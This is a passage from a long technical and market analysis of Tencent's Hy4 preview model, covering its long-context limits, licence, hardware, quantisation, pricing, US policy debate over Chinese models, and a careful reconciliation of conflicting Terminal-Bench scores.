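If the indexer leaves out a relevant token, none of the 64 heads in that layer can use it. In Hy4 preview, the omission affects every layer that shares the selection, which is nearly four layers on average, including the one that made it. For example, a contract might set a payment deadline on page 10 and make an exception for one supplier on page 600. A model that retrieves the deadline but misses the exception will probably give a confident but wrong answer, with no sign that a clause is missing.

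A single miss is often harmless. Another of the 21 indexers may select the token, or one may select it when the model generates its next word. Later tokens can also carry the token's information. If page 601 discusses the exception, for example, the model may already have combined the two when it processed that page.

There is some direct evidence that sharing selections between layers loses information. *LatentIndex* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lets groups of layers share stored data while each layer still makes its own selection. On DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5, these selections captured up to 3.28 percentage points more of the heads' attention than IndexCache's did. The difference is modest, and the tokens that IndexCache missed may have been unimportant, but an average can hide an occasional miss that changes the answer.

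Tasks that depend on many parts of a text at once may be harder for this design than finding a single fact. Even if all 21 indexers selected different tokens, the model could directly attend to at most 43,008 of them while writing one token, about 4% of a full window. Adding up every payment in a long ledger therefore depends on intermediate results, either inside the network or in the model's written reasoning. An agent can avoid the problem by writing a short program to do the sum.

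Tests with short inputs would not reveal these weaknesses. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, keeping only every fourth indexer lowered scores by 7.2 points on long texts but only 0.8 points on general and reasoning tasks. A high score on ordinary coding or science questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can use a million tokens well.

### How much of the window is tested

Tencent lists a context length of one million tokens in Hy4 preview's specifications, but the text of the model card does not describe any test of how accurately the model uses information at that length.

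vLLM's usage guide covers a more basic question, whether the software runs. On eight AMD MI355X chips, its default verified window is 262,144 tokens, a quarter of the maximum. The compressed version of the model also starts with the full window, and the remaining memory has room for 1.21 requests of that size, so in practice for one at a time. On eight of the older MI325X chips, the verified setup stops at 139,264 tokens.

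The experiments on other models don't fill the gap. Bai and colleagues measured speed only up to 200,000 tokens and extrapolated to predict larger gains beyond that. Anyone planning to give Hy4 preview several hundred thousand tokens should first test it on similar material, with known facts placed at different depths and some questions that require combining several of them.

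## Licence, hardware and price

Companies can use Hy4 preview commercially without paying Tencent, but running it at the precision Tencent recommends requires a server with eight high-end chips. Renting access is much cheaper for occasional use.

### What the licence allows

Tencent released Hy4 preview under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence which lets anyone run, modify, redistribute and sell the model, and keep their changes private. Tencent cannot revoke this permission from people who follow the terms, even if it chooses a different licence for later models.

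Most of the conditions apply only to people who distribute copies, who must include the licence text, keep the existing copyright notices and mark any files they have changed. A company that runs the model on its own servers has none of these duties, even if it charges customers for access. The licence also covers any Tencent patents that the model uses, but a user who sues over patents in the model loses that protection. It includes no warranty and no right to use Tencent's trademarks.

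Tencent's licence terms were stricter in the spring. *Hy3 preview*, the model card for the April release, lists the company's own Hy Community License. According to *Hy3 preview JANGTQ K*, by JANGQ-AI, a developer who converted that model for Apple computers, the licence bans commercial use and excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. The exclusion is plausible because Tencent (2025) excluded the same three territories from its licence for an image model, HunyuanImage 3.0. JANGQ-AI's summary is the only evidence for the ban on commercial use. Tencent switched to Apache 2.0 with the finished Hy3 in July and kept it for Hy4 preview.

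The licences of two of Hy4 preview's closest rivals set extra conditions for companies that sell access to models. Kimi K3's licence, as quoted by Willison in *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”* (2026), requires such a company to sign an agreement with Moonshot AI before any commercial use if it and its affiliates together have revenue above $20 million over 12 months. GLM-5.3's threshold is $10 billion, and companies above it must pass a security review by Zhipu. Zhipu decides what the review covers, according to *GLM-5.3*, a reading of the licence by the Italian IT firm noze. Products that only build GLM-5.3 into a specific feature are exempt. DeepSeek-V3.2, the source of Hy4 preview's attention design, uses the MIT licence, which is as permissive as Apache 2.0 but doesn't mention patents.

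An ordinary business would rarely notice these differences, but a cloud provider would. They could also affect prices, since a model that anyone may host should attract more competing hosts. But despite the restrictions on Kimi K3, Willison found seven providers offering it on the day Moonshot released the weights, most of them at Moonshot's own price.

The licence covers only what Tencent published, not the base model, the training data or the original training code. In Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Stanford computer scientist James Landay says organisations should be cautious about models whose origins they cannot fully examine, and warns that some might "phone home" with users' data. Weights are only numbers and cannot do this by themselves. The risk comes from the software that runs the model, or from an agent with internet access. Hy4 preview's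 standard loading instructions use only the code in a widely used library, whereas those in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* involve allowing code that comes with the model.

### Eight chips for the official version

Tencent trained and published the weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. The main model and its drafting layer together have 780 billion weights, so the download is 1.56 terabytes, as Willison reported. Hy3 took up 598 gigabytes. Kimi K3 has 3.6 times as many parameters as Hy4 preview, but its files are also 1.56 terabytes because Moonshot stores its weights at an average of about 4.5 bits each.

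Tencent also published an 8-bit version of roughly 780 gigabytes. Tencent's instructions for vLLM and SGLang, a similar program, split this version across eight GPUs, the chips that run most large models, so each GPU holds about 98 gigabytes of weights. That is too much for NVIDIA's H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory, but leaves room on the H200, which has 141.

The memory left on each GPU limits how much text the model can handle. All 64 attention heads share one compressed list per token, so when a model is split this way, each GPU normally keeps its own copy of the whole key-value cache. For a full context window, the cache needs 54 gigabytes even in the 8-bit format, but an H200 would have only about 43 gigabytes left. To use the whole window, an operator would need GPUs with more memory or a different way of dividing the work.

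Hy4 has the same number of parameters as the preview, so it should need about as much memory for its weights.

### A "1-bit" version that averages 2.4 bits

Smaller versions exist for people with less hardware. Tencent's compression toolkit, AngelSlim, has its own page on Hugging Face, and a contributor, HongHuang, announced in *Hy4-Preview GGUF 量化版本已经就绪 (1-bit to 4-bit)* that the page now offered versions "from 4 bit to 1 bit". The smallest is 213.66 gibibytes, a binary unit slightly larger than the gigabyte, or 229.4 billion bytes. The converted file has about 770 billion weights, apparently because it leaves out the drafting layer:

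229.4 billion bytes × 8 / 770 billion weights = 2.38 bits per weight

Treating the size as 213 ordinary gigabytes and dividing by 780 billion weights gives 2.2 bits per weight, which is a little too low. A true 1-bit version would take up less than 100 gigabytes.

The name comes from the format of some of the weights. AngelSlim stores these in groups of four. One weight in each group becomes zero, and the other three become either +d or −d. There are four places for the zero and eight combinations of signs, so a group has 32 possible patterns, which take five bits to record. Every 256 weights share one 16-bit value of d:

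(64 × 5 + 16) / 256 = 1.3125 bits per weight

The format's original encoder sets d to the largest weight in the block, which works well for models trained to have only these three values but badly for an ordinary model. Suppose a block contains 0.1, 0.2, −0.3 and 1.0, and the encoder turns the 0.1 into zero. If d is 1, the squared errors add up to 1.14. If d is 0.5, the average size of the other three weights, they add up to 0.39. AngelSlim chooses d to minimise this error, giving more importance to weights that have more effect when the model processes sample text. In a test on 1,200 rows of weights from the experts, this cut the weighted error by 89.7%.

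Only about 187 billion weights, a quarter of the model, use this format. They are in the first two of each expert's three matrices, in 29 of the 77 expert layers. The same matrices in the other 48 layers use about two bits per weight. The third matrix uses about three because its errors go straight into the residual streams. AngelSlim keeps the indexers mostly at eight bits, because they select which 2,048 tokens the model can use, and leaves the routers at 32 bits.

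AngelSlim does not report how much accuracy the finished version loses. The best available guide is a version of nearly the same size by qtum, who compared three compressed versions with the original. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. A value of 3 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. The last column shows how often the compressed model and the original gave the same next token the highest probability.

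| qtum's version | Size | Bits per weight | Perplexity | Same first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,542 GB | 16 | 2.94 | – |
| IQ4_XS | 417 GB | 4.33 | 3.08 | 90.5% |
| Q2_K | 290 GB | 3.01 | 3.89 | 80.4% |
| IQ2_XS | 235 GB | 2.44 | 4.96 | 73.4% |

At 2.44 bits, the model's top-ranked token changes more than a quarter of the time. Many of those changes are harmless, such as swapping one synonym for another, but an agent generates thousands of tokens in a session, and a wrong one can cause errors in the rest. The loss in AngelSlim's version may be larger or smaller because it uses a different mix of formats.

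These tests also don't measure whether a compressed model still selects the right tokens from a long document. qtum tested passages of 512 tokens, and the model attends to every token until there are more than 2,048.

Careful compression does not remove the worst errors either. qtum made the 3-bit version twice, once using sample text to find the most important weights and once without it. Using the sample text reduced the average difference from the original model's predictions by 24%, but reduced the difference at the 99.9th percentile by only 1.8%.

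AngelSlim's version is also slow. It generated about 20 tokens per second on eight NVIDIA H20 GPUs. It needs a modified copy of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, but qtum's versions have worked with the standard program since early September.

Hy4 flash has been another option since November for anyone with about 230 gigabytes of memory. It has about 224 billion parameters, so at eight bits each it would take up about as much space as the "1-bit" Hy4 preview. Eight-bit compression usually reduces accuracy only slightly, so Hy4 flash may well be the better choice. With 12 billion active parameters, it should also be faster.

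### What the API costs

Developers who rent the model pay for the tokens it reads (input) and writes (output). At launch, Hy4 preview cost $0.834 per million input tokens and $2.501 per million output tokens, according to DataNorth's *Tencent releases Hy4 preview*. Kimi K3 cost $3 for input and $15 for output. Fortune (2026) listed July output prices of $0.87 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and $50 for Anthropic's Fable. Hy4 preview was cheap compared with American models, but its output cost nearly three times as much as that of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has the same number of active parameters. Hy4 itself may be priced differently from the preview.

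The cost of running an agent depends heavily on a third price, for cached input. A model has no memory between requests, so the harness sends the whole conversation again at every step. Suppose an agent takes 40 steps and each adds 2,500 tokens of instructions, results and the model's own writing. The conversation ends at 100,000 tokens, but the model has received about two million, most of them several times. A provider can save the key-value cache from the previous step and charge less for the tokens it doesn't need to process again.

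The next table gives the cost of a session with two million input tokens, 90% of them cached, and 50,000 output tokens. It uses a cached price of $0.042 per million tokens, about a twentieth of the normal input price.

| | Tokens | Cost with caching | Cost without caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated input | 1,800,000 | $0.08 | $1.50 |
| New input | 200,000 | $0.17 | $0.17 |
| Output | 50,000 | $0.13 | $0.13 |
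| Total | 2,050,000 | $0.37 | $1.79 |

Caching reduces the cost by about 80%, but it works only while the start of the conversation stays exactly the same. A harness that puts the current time at the top of every request loses almost all of the saving. If only half of the input were cached, the session would cost $1.00. Long reasoning adds less to the cost at these prices. If the model wrote twice as much, the output would cost another 13 cents, plus a little for reading it back at later steps. Real tasks vary widely in how many tokens they use, so these totals illustrate the pricing and are not typical costs.

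A company would save money by running the model itself only if it kept the server busy around the clock. If a GPU costs $3 an hour to rent, eight cost $24 an hour, which would pay for about 65 of these sessions through the API. Better reasons for a company to host the model itself are control over its data and the freedom to modify the model.

### The American argument over Chinese models

Politicians in the United States are debating whether companies should use Chinese open-weight models. On 20 November 2026, two Republican House committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, published the results of a seven-month investigation. Their foreword (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026) compares the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was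 cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes what the chairmen found when they looked at three companies in detail. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a model from Moonshot AI. DoorDash had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers.

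The companies use these models mostly for their cost and quality. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said the company had halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Kimi and GLM models, according to Fortune's July article. DoorDash's technology chief, Andy Fang, said his company gave Kimi "lower-level work". According to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026), Thomson Reuters adapted Qwen for document review that had previously run on Anthropic's Claude, and its technology chief, Joel Hron, argued that specialising a strong open model can give good results at lower cost. In a July letter quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the committee chairs acknowledged that the models can offer "competitive capabilities, lower costs, greater customization".

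They object that these advantages bring long-term risks. They accuse leading Chinese developers of copying American models by collecting the models' answers on a large scale, and Beijing of using low prices to make other countries dependent. They also cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics, and they warn that users can remove the safeguards from downloaded weights. Smalley reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) that their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight programme and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

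The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. DoorDash told the committees that replacing a model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses to another model almost immediately. That is much easier than replacing equipment on thousands of towers. But a model is harder to trace than a radio. The public learned what Composer 2 was based on only after an outside developer identified it.

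The investigation was not about Tencent. Its foreword singles out Zhipu and DeepSeek, and the Chinese models identified at Airbnb and Anysphere came from Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Tencent released Hy4's weights on the day the chairmen published their findings, so they could not have examined that version. But the proposed restrictions would cover Chinese models in general, including Tencent's. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that a Tencent model was among the five most used on OpenRouter in mid-July.

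Tencent loosened its licence between April and July, so Hy4 preview poorly fits the chairmen's warning that Chinese developers are tightening their licences now that companies rely on their models. The warning is true of Kimi K3. A company that has downloaded Hy4 preview can keep using it even if Tencent later tightens the licence, although it would still depend on Tencent for improvements. The accusation of copying is harder to assess because Tencent has not disclosed how much of the training data came from other models.

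No ban on private companies' use of Chinese models appears imminent. Nearly 200 American start-ups wrote to the government to oppose restrictions, according to *Why Chinese open-source AI models are indispensable to U.S. tech players* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper People's Daily Online. In November, the Trump administration was considering a milder rule that would require companies to disclose publicly that they use Chinese models, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Such a rule could discourage companies from choosing Hy4 preview even though its licence permits its use.

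## Benchmark scores from Tencent and from outside testers

Tencent reported that Hy4 preview scored 85.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. That would make it about as good as the best American models of the summer. In an outside run listed in Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), it scored 55.1% and ranked 50th of 76 entries. The preview's slowness probably explains part of the difference, and the harness may explain a little more, but perhaps half of the difference has no good explanation yet.

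### What the benchmarks ask

Each Terminal-Bench task consists of an instruction, a prepared computer environment and a test script, according to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench*. The model types commands, reads the output and decides what to try next, and the script then checks the result. In one task, the model must train a program to classify Yelp reviews. The program's file must be smaller than 150 megabytes, and its accuracy must reach 0.62 on reviews the model never sees. There is no partial credit, so a program with an accuracy of 0.61 scores zero.

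The benchmark has changed quickly, and a score means little without the version number:

| Version | Tasks | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 89 | Corrected 28 of the tasks in version 2.0 |
| 3.0 | 74 | Introduced harder tasks from a wider range of work |
| 4.0 | 66 | Removed eight tasks, revised 20, and reset the limits on time, processors and memory |

Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* explains the corrections in version 2.1. Some tasks relied on outside software that had changed, and some had tests that did not match the instructions. Others allowed too little time or computing power for a correct solution to finish.

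Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro tests how well a model can change existing software. The model receives a real project's source code and a description of a bug or missing feature, then writes the change. The scoring program runs the project's own tests to check that the change makes the relevant failing tests pass without breaking any that passed before. DeepSWE, from the data company Datacurve, also covers software engineering.

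GPQA Diamond is an exam with 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs get 65% right, while skilled people from other fields get 34% even with web access, according to Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, which also covers the tester's other evaluations. The model needs no tools and answers each question in one go, so the exam is a weak test of whether it can carry out a long piece of work.

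For financial work, the best outside evidence comes from Finance Agent v2.1 and Tax Agent Bench, two tests in Vals AI's *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks*. In Finance Agent, the model researches the kind of question a financial analyst might receive, and a panel of AI judges grades the answer against a rubric, or list of required points. Tax Agent Bench is stricter, because an answer that misses any point on its rubric gets no credit.

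### Tencent's scores

Tencent's results show large gains over Hy3. Sources disagree slightly about Hy3's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so the table gives both figures.

| Benchmark | Hy3 | Hy4 preview |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 28.0% | 64.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 57.9% | 65.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 70.8% or 71.7% | 85.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | – | 92.3% |

The improvement over Hy3 varies a lot by test. The share of tasks the model failed fell by half on DeepSWE, from 72.0% to 35.7%, and by about half on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On SWE-bench Pro it fell by less than a fifth, from 42.1% to 34.3%. A team deciding whether to switch from Hy3 should probably plan for the smaller gain.

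Hy4 preview got about 15 of the 198 GPQA questions wrong. A two-point difference between models is about four questions, which could be due to chance. The score is good evidence that the model knows a lot of science, but it doesn't help in choosing between Hy4 preview and another strong model.

The model's page on Hugging Face, the site that hosts its files, also shows evaluation results. Users of the site added the scores for GPQA, DeepSWE, SWE-bench Pro and several other benchmarks as "community evaluation results", according to the discussion list on Tencent's page. The GPQA score is the same 92.3% that Tencent reported, so it is most likely a copy rather than the result of an independent test.

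### Vals AI's results for the preview and for Hy4

Vals AI runs its own evaluations and creates many of its benchmarks. Its main index combines tests of coding, finance, tax and legal work. Hy4 preview scored 53.2% on version 2.2 of the index, and the finished Hy4 scored 59.4%. The table compares them with some other open-weight models and the highest scorer, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, whose weights are not public.

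| Model | Vals Index v2.2 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 71.3% | 65.2% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 61.3% | – |
| GLM-5.3 | 59.7% | – |
| Hy4 | 59.4% | 39.4% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 56.4% | 26.3% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 56.1% | 12.6% |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 53.8% | 25.3% |
| Hy4 preview | 53.2% | 8.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 53.0% | 17.2% |

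On the index, Hy4 preview scored about the same as the much larger Kimi K3 and 6.5 points below GLM-5.3, which is about its own size. Tencent's blind ratings put the preview slightly ahead of both, which fits the outside results for Kimi K3 better than those for GLM-5.3. The finished Hy4 scored almost as high as GLM-5.3. By then Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3.1 Pro, so Hy4 entered the index fourth among open-weight models and 13th of 33 overall.

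Hy4 was also fairly cheap to run, at $1.72 per test, compared with $6.44 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and $17.94 for Claude Fable 5.2. But low prices are no longer rare at this level of performance. Meta's Muse Ember, which Vals AI tested later, scored 60.5% at $0.15 per test.

The individual tests are more useful than the index for judging how well the model suits a particular job. These results are all for Hy4, not the preview. The last column gives a leading model's score on the same test.

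| Test | Kind of work | Hy4 | Rank | Leading model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent v2.1 | Financial research | 64.7% | 11th of 36 | 69.5% |
| Tax Agent Bench | Tax questions | 34.4% | 15th of 81 | 52.3% |
| EMB v1.1 | Finance | 66.2% | 28th of 38 | 77.4% |
| Vibe Code Bench | Building web apps | 81.0% | 29th of 124 | 93.8% |
| Legal Research Bench | Legal research | 41.4% | 28th of 90 | 55.8% |
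| HLAB-Vals-1.1 | Longer legal assignments | 12.5% | 16th of 34 | 27.1% |

Tencent presents its Hy4 models as tools for financial analysis, and the evidence for that is mixed. Hy4 did well at financial research, finishing only five points behind the leader, but it came in the bottom third on EMB. It beat most models on tax, yet fully met the requirements in only about one case out of three. A finance team could use a model like this for research and first drafts if someone checks the results, but should not let it prepare tax advice alone.

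Another outside result for the preview comes from a Hugging Face user, zli12321, who submitted a score of 15 out of 77 tasks (19.5%) on Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench 2.0 to Tencent's model page. This benchmark uses a separate set of tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, so the result doesn't settle the disagreement about that benchmark. It is also a single submission and doesn't show how the preview compares with its rivals. It does fit the general pattern that Hy4 preview struggles with long tasks in a terminal.

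### Which terminal score belongs to which test

Radar Digital's *Tencent Hy4* (2026) reported that the model's score on "terminal tasks" rose from 8.08% for the preview to 39.39% for Hy4. Vals AI's entry shows that both scores come from Terminal-Bench 4.0. Nearly all models score much lower on that version, so the gap between these scores and Tencent's figure of 85.4% does not show that the company exaggerated. Kimi K3, for example, fell from 80.9% on version 2.1 to 17.2% on version 4.0.

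The precise percentages also reveal how many attempts they rest on. All of Vals's scores for version 4.0 are multiples of 1/198, and 198 is three times 66. Those for version 2.1 are multiples of 1/267, or three times 89. The tester therefore seems to have run every task three times and averaged the results:

| Model and version | Score | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Hy4 preview on 2.1 | 55.06% | 147 of 267 |
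| Hy4 preview on 4.0 | 8.08% | 16 of 198 |
| Hy4 on 4.0 | 39.39% | 78 of 198 |

The increase from 16 successes to 78 is probably the strongest outside evidence that Hy4 is a better agent than the preview. The comparison is fair because the same tester used the same benchmark for both models. The jump is large, but Moonshot AI also had a large one, from 17.2% with Kimi K3 to 63.6% with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

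The real conflict is between 85.4% and 55.1% on version 2.1. Tencent's figure corresponds to 76 of the 89 tasks, and the outside figure to an average of 49. Chance can't explain that. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the outside score would be:

√(0.55 × 0.45 / 267) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points

Tencent's score would have a standard error of about 4 points if it came from a single run. The 30-point gap is about six times the combined error.

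### Could the harness explain the gap?

Vals AI ran Hy4 preview in Terminus 2, the harness from Terminal-Bench's own developers. A different harness could have helped the model, for example by giving it better tools for editing files. On Terminal-Bench's leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78.2% in Terminus 2 and 83.4% in OpenAI's own harness, Codex CLI. Claude Fable 5 gained 2.7 points from Anthropic's harness, Claude Code. Both differences are much smaller than 30 points. Tencent likewise found that Hy3's accuracy varied by at most 4% between harnesses.

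The same leaderboard makes it possible to check the outside tester's work:

| Model and harness | Terminal-Bench's leaderboard | Vals AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Terminus 2 | 78.2% | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 in Terminus 2 | 80.4% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 78.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 83.4% | 57.3% |

With Terminus 2, the scores agree closely, which gives some support to the 55.1% result because it shows that the tester's setup doesn't lower all scores. With the companies' own harnesses, the scores differ by 9 and 26 points, even though both lists name the same model and harness. The gap for GPT-5.5 is almost as large as the one for Hy4 preview. The outside run in Codex averaged 3 minutes 22 seconds per task, less than half as long as the same model took in Terminus 2, so the model may have used a lower reasoning setting or stopped early.

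Terminus 2 might also be a poor fit for Hy4 preview. The harness instructs the model to write its commands in JSON, a structured format, but doesn't restrict its output to valid JSON. If a reply is invalid, the harness returns a warning and prompts the model again. Hy3 preview sometimes ignored the required output format, and if Hy4 preview still does, it would lose time on rejected replies. The published results don't show how often this happened.

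### Long reasoning and time limits

Slowness is a better explanation. Vals AI stopped each attempt at a time limit, so a model can lose a task that it would have solved a few minutes later. Hy4 preview took an average of 18 minutes 29 seconds per task, while Kimi K3 took 10 minutes and GLM-5.3 took 13. Only two entries on the list were slower than Hy4 preview. This fits Tencent's warning at launch about overlong reasoning.

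The other slow models also scored poorly. Of the seven entries that averaged more than 17 minutes per task, Hy4 preview scored highest, at 55.1%. This is only weak evidence that time limits lowered the scores, because a weak model also takes longer when it keeps trying things that don't work. Comparing models from the same developer gives stronger evidence. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro beats the smaller MiMo V2.6 Flash on the overall index, 57.8% to 54.8%, but on Terminal-Bench 2.1 it took two minutes longer per task and scored 8.6 points lower. DeepSeek V4 Pro took three minutes longer than V4 Flash and scored 12.4 points lower. Time limits are the most natural explanation for the larger models' lower scores, and they may have reduced Hy4 preview's score by at least as much.

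How much of the delay came from the model's long reasoning and how much from slow servers? The cost gives a rough answer. Each task used about 690,000 tokens and cost $0.14. Even if every input token had been cached, at $0.042 per million, the number of output tokens, x (in millions), could have been no higher than:

2.501x + 0.042 × (0.69 − x) = 0.14

x = 0.045, or about 45,000 tokens

Over 18 and a half minutes, that is at most about 41 tokens per second, including the time the commands took to run. A server producing 120 tokens per second could write the same 45,000 tokens in just over six minutes. If the listed cost reflects Tencent's normal prices, the preview was slow partly because of where it ran.

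The same open-weight model can run at very different speeds on different providers. In a comparison by Vals AI, Kimi K3 ran five times as fast on Baseten as on Moonshot's own service. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ran at 103 tokens per second on Fireworks and 286 on DeepSeek's service. A benchmark with a time limit therefore partly measures the provider's speed. If Tencent ran the preview on its own fast servers, or with more generous limits, its score would have been higher for reasons unrelated to the model's ability.

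### Serving faults and settings

A provider can also make a model less accurate, for example by compressing its weights too far or handling its tool calls incorrectly. In the same comparison, each provider's overall accuracy was within the margin of error of the original developer's service. The one large exception was in legal tasks, where Kimi K3 scored 60.6% through Baseten and 75.8% through Moonshot. Faults of that size are possible for Hy4 preview too, particularly since it was a new model with an unusual design, but they seem to be uncommon.

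The wrong reasoning setting is less likely. Hy4 preview reasons by default, and the template that Willison examined returns an error if a program passes an empty value, so a tester could not easily switch off reasoning by accident. A model that answered without reasoning is also unlikely to have taken 18 minutes per task. Vals AI tested the finished Hy4 with the values that Tencent recommends for the preview, a temperature of 0.9 (which controls how random the choice of each token is) and a top_p of 1.0 (which leaves all tokens available).

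The limit on output length might have mattered more. The entry for Hy4 lists a limit of 64,000 output tokens, while the same tester allowed Kimi K3.1 Pro and MiniMax-M3.1-Flash 262,000. If the preview had the same limit as Hy4, a very long chain of reasoning could have reached it before the model typed its next command. This would have been rare on version 2.1, because the preview averaged at most about 45,000 tokens per task, spread over many replies. It could have happened more often on the harder tasks of version 4.0. Terminal-Bench's developers found that the two main errors left in that version were models exceeding the output limit and models refusing to do the task.

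### What the harder versions suggest

Version 4.0 helps test the time-limit explanation. Its developers first ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than they needed, then chose limits that would not affect the scores. If Hy4 preview could solve 85% of version 2.1 with enough time, it should have done fairly well on version 4.0, but it solved 8.1% of the tasks, less than half of Kimi K3's 17.2%.

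Other models give an idea of what to expect from a given score on version 2.1. The figures for version 3.0 come from Terminal-Bench, which ran GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and the other three models in Claude Code:

| Model | Version 2.1 (Vals AI) | Version 3.0 (Terminal-Bench) | Version 4.0 (Vals AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.6% | – | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.8% | 34.4% | – |
| Kimi K3 | 80.9% | – | 17.2% |
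| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 33.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.9% | 21.1% | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 67.8% | 5.1% | – |
| Hy4 preview | 55.1% | – | 8.1% |

The models that scored around 85% on version 2.1 scored well above 8% on the later versions. Hy4 preview's results look more like those of GLM-5.2, which scored 67.8% on version 2.1. This comparison is rough, since versions 3.0 and 4.0 are different tests and the same slow server or output limit may have lowered the preview's scores in both outside runs. The outside tester's version 4.0 results seem generally reliable, because Artificial Analysis tested two of the same models and got similar scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67.2%, against the outside tester's 63.6%, and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 65.2%, against 63.1%.

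As a crude estimate, the pairs of sibling models suggest that time limits could have lowered the preview's score by about 10 points, and a harness that suited it better might have added another 5, judging by GPT-5.5. Adjusting for both would raise its score from 55% to about 70%, which is also roughly where its result on version 4.0 would place it. The remaining 15 points or so could come from faults in the outside run, favourable conditions in Tencent's, or both. Counting the timeouts, rejected replies and wrong answers in the logs of the two runs would show which.

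The exact figure matters less to someone choosing a model today, because the preview is slow in an ordinary agent setup for paying users too. A score it can't reach within the time limit is of limited use to a developer waiting for a bug fix. But a company that wants to run long jobs overnight would be right to rate the preview above 55.1%.

Hy4 preview cost $0.14 per attempt and had a 55% success rate, so each solved task cost about $0.25, compared with $0.42 for Kimi K3 and $0.43 for GLM-5.3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost only $0.13 per solved task, with a success rate of 74.5%, and took little more than half the time.

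### What a developer's own scores can show

Tencent's scores are most useful for comparing Hy4 preview with Hy3. If the company tested both in the same way, a harness or time limit that favoured its models would have raised both scores, and the difference between them would still be informative. That makes the gains on DeepSWE and SWE-bench Pro more believable than the preview's exact rank among rival models. Developers usually take some rivals' scores from other companies' announcements, and those companies may have tested under different conditions.

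Small choices in testing can change a score a lot. The outside results give the average success rate for a single attempt. If a model had a 55% chance of solving each task on each attempt, keeping the better of two attempts would raise its score to 80%, and keeping the best of three would raise it to 91%. The actual gain would be smaller because real tasks vary in difficulty. There is no sign that Tencent scored Terminal-Bench this way, but a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the scoring rules. A developer also chooses which benchmarks to publish and can adjust its harness until the model does well, whereas an outside tester generally runs dozens of models in the same setup.

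In the launch statement quoted by IntuitionLabs, Tencent says Hy4 preview took part in the automated optimisation of "evaluation frameworks", so the model had some part in its own testing. Tuning an evaluation is legitimate if it removes faults, such as a tool that crashes, but not if it selects whichever setup gives the highest score.

Contamination can also inflate scores. If a benchmark's questions or solutions end up in the training data, the model can remember an answer instead of working it out. Outsiders can't check for this directly without Tencent's training data. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Investing in Vals*, warn that public tests leak into training data and that developers optimise their models for them. They work for a venture capital firm that has invested in a company selling independent tests, so they have an interest in saying this, but the risk is well known. Terminal-Bench's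 files include a unique marker string that developers can use to find and remove them from training data, but this works only if developers choose to look for it.

Contamination can't easily explain the gap on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Tencent and the outside tester used the same public tasks, so a model that had memorised the solutions should have done well in both runs. Contamination could help explain why a model does much worse on version 4.0 than on 2.1, although harder tasks are enough to explain that. Tests with private questions are the safest from contamination. HLAB-Vals-1.1, the legal test on which Hy4 scored 12.5%, uses a private set of tasks from the legal software company Harvey.

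In November, Tencent's Hy team said that it does not train its models for leaderboards and that older benchmarks are saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. The claim about saturation is largely true. Terminal-Bench's developers gave the same reason for replacing version 2.1, and Vals AI stopped using that version for new models after the leaders had passed 87%. Saturation is a reason to ignore small differences between top models, but it doesn't explain why a model would score 55%, with 40 of the 89 tasks unsolved. Tencent also used the same benchmark to promote the preview in August.

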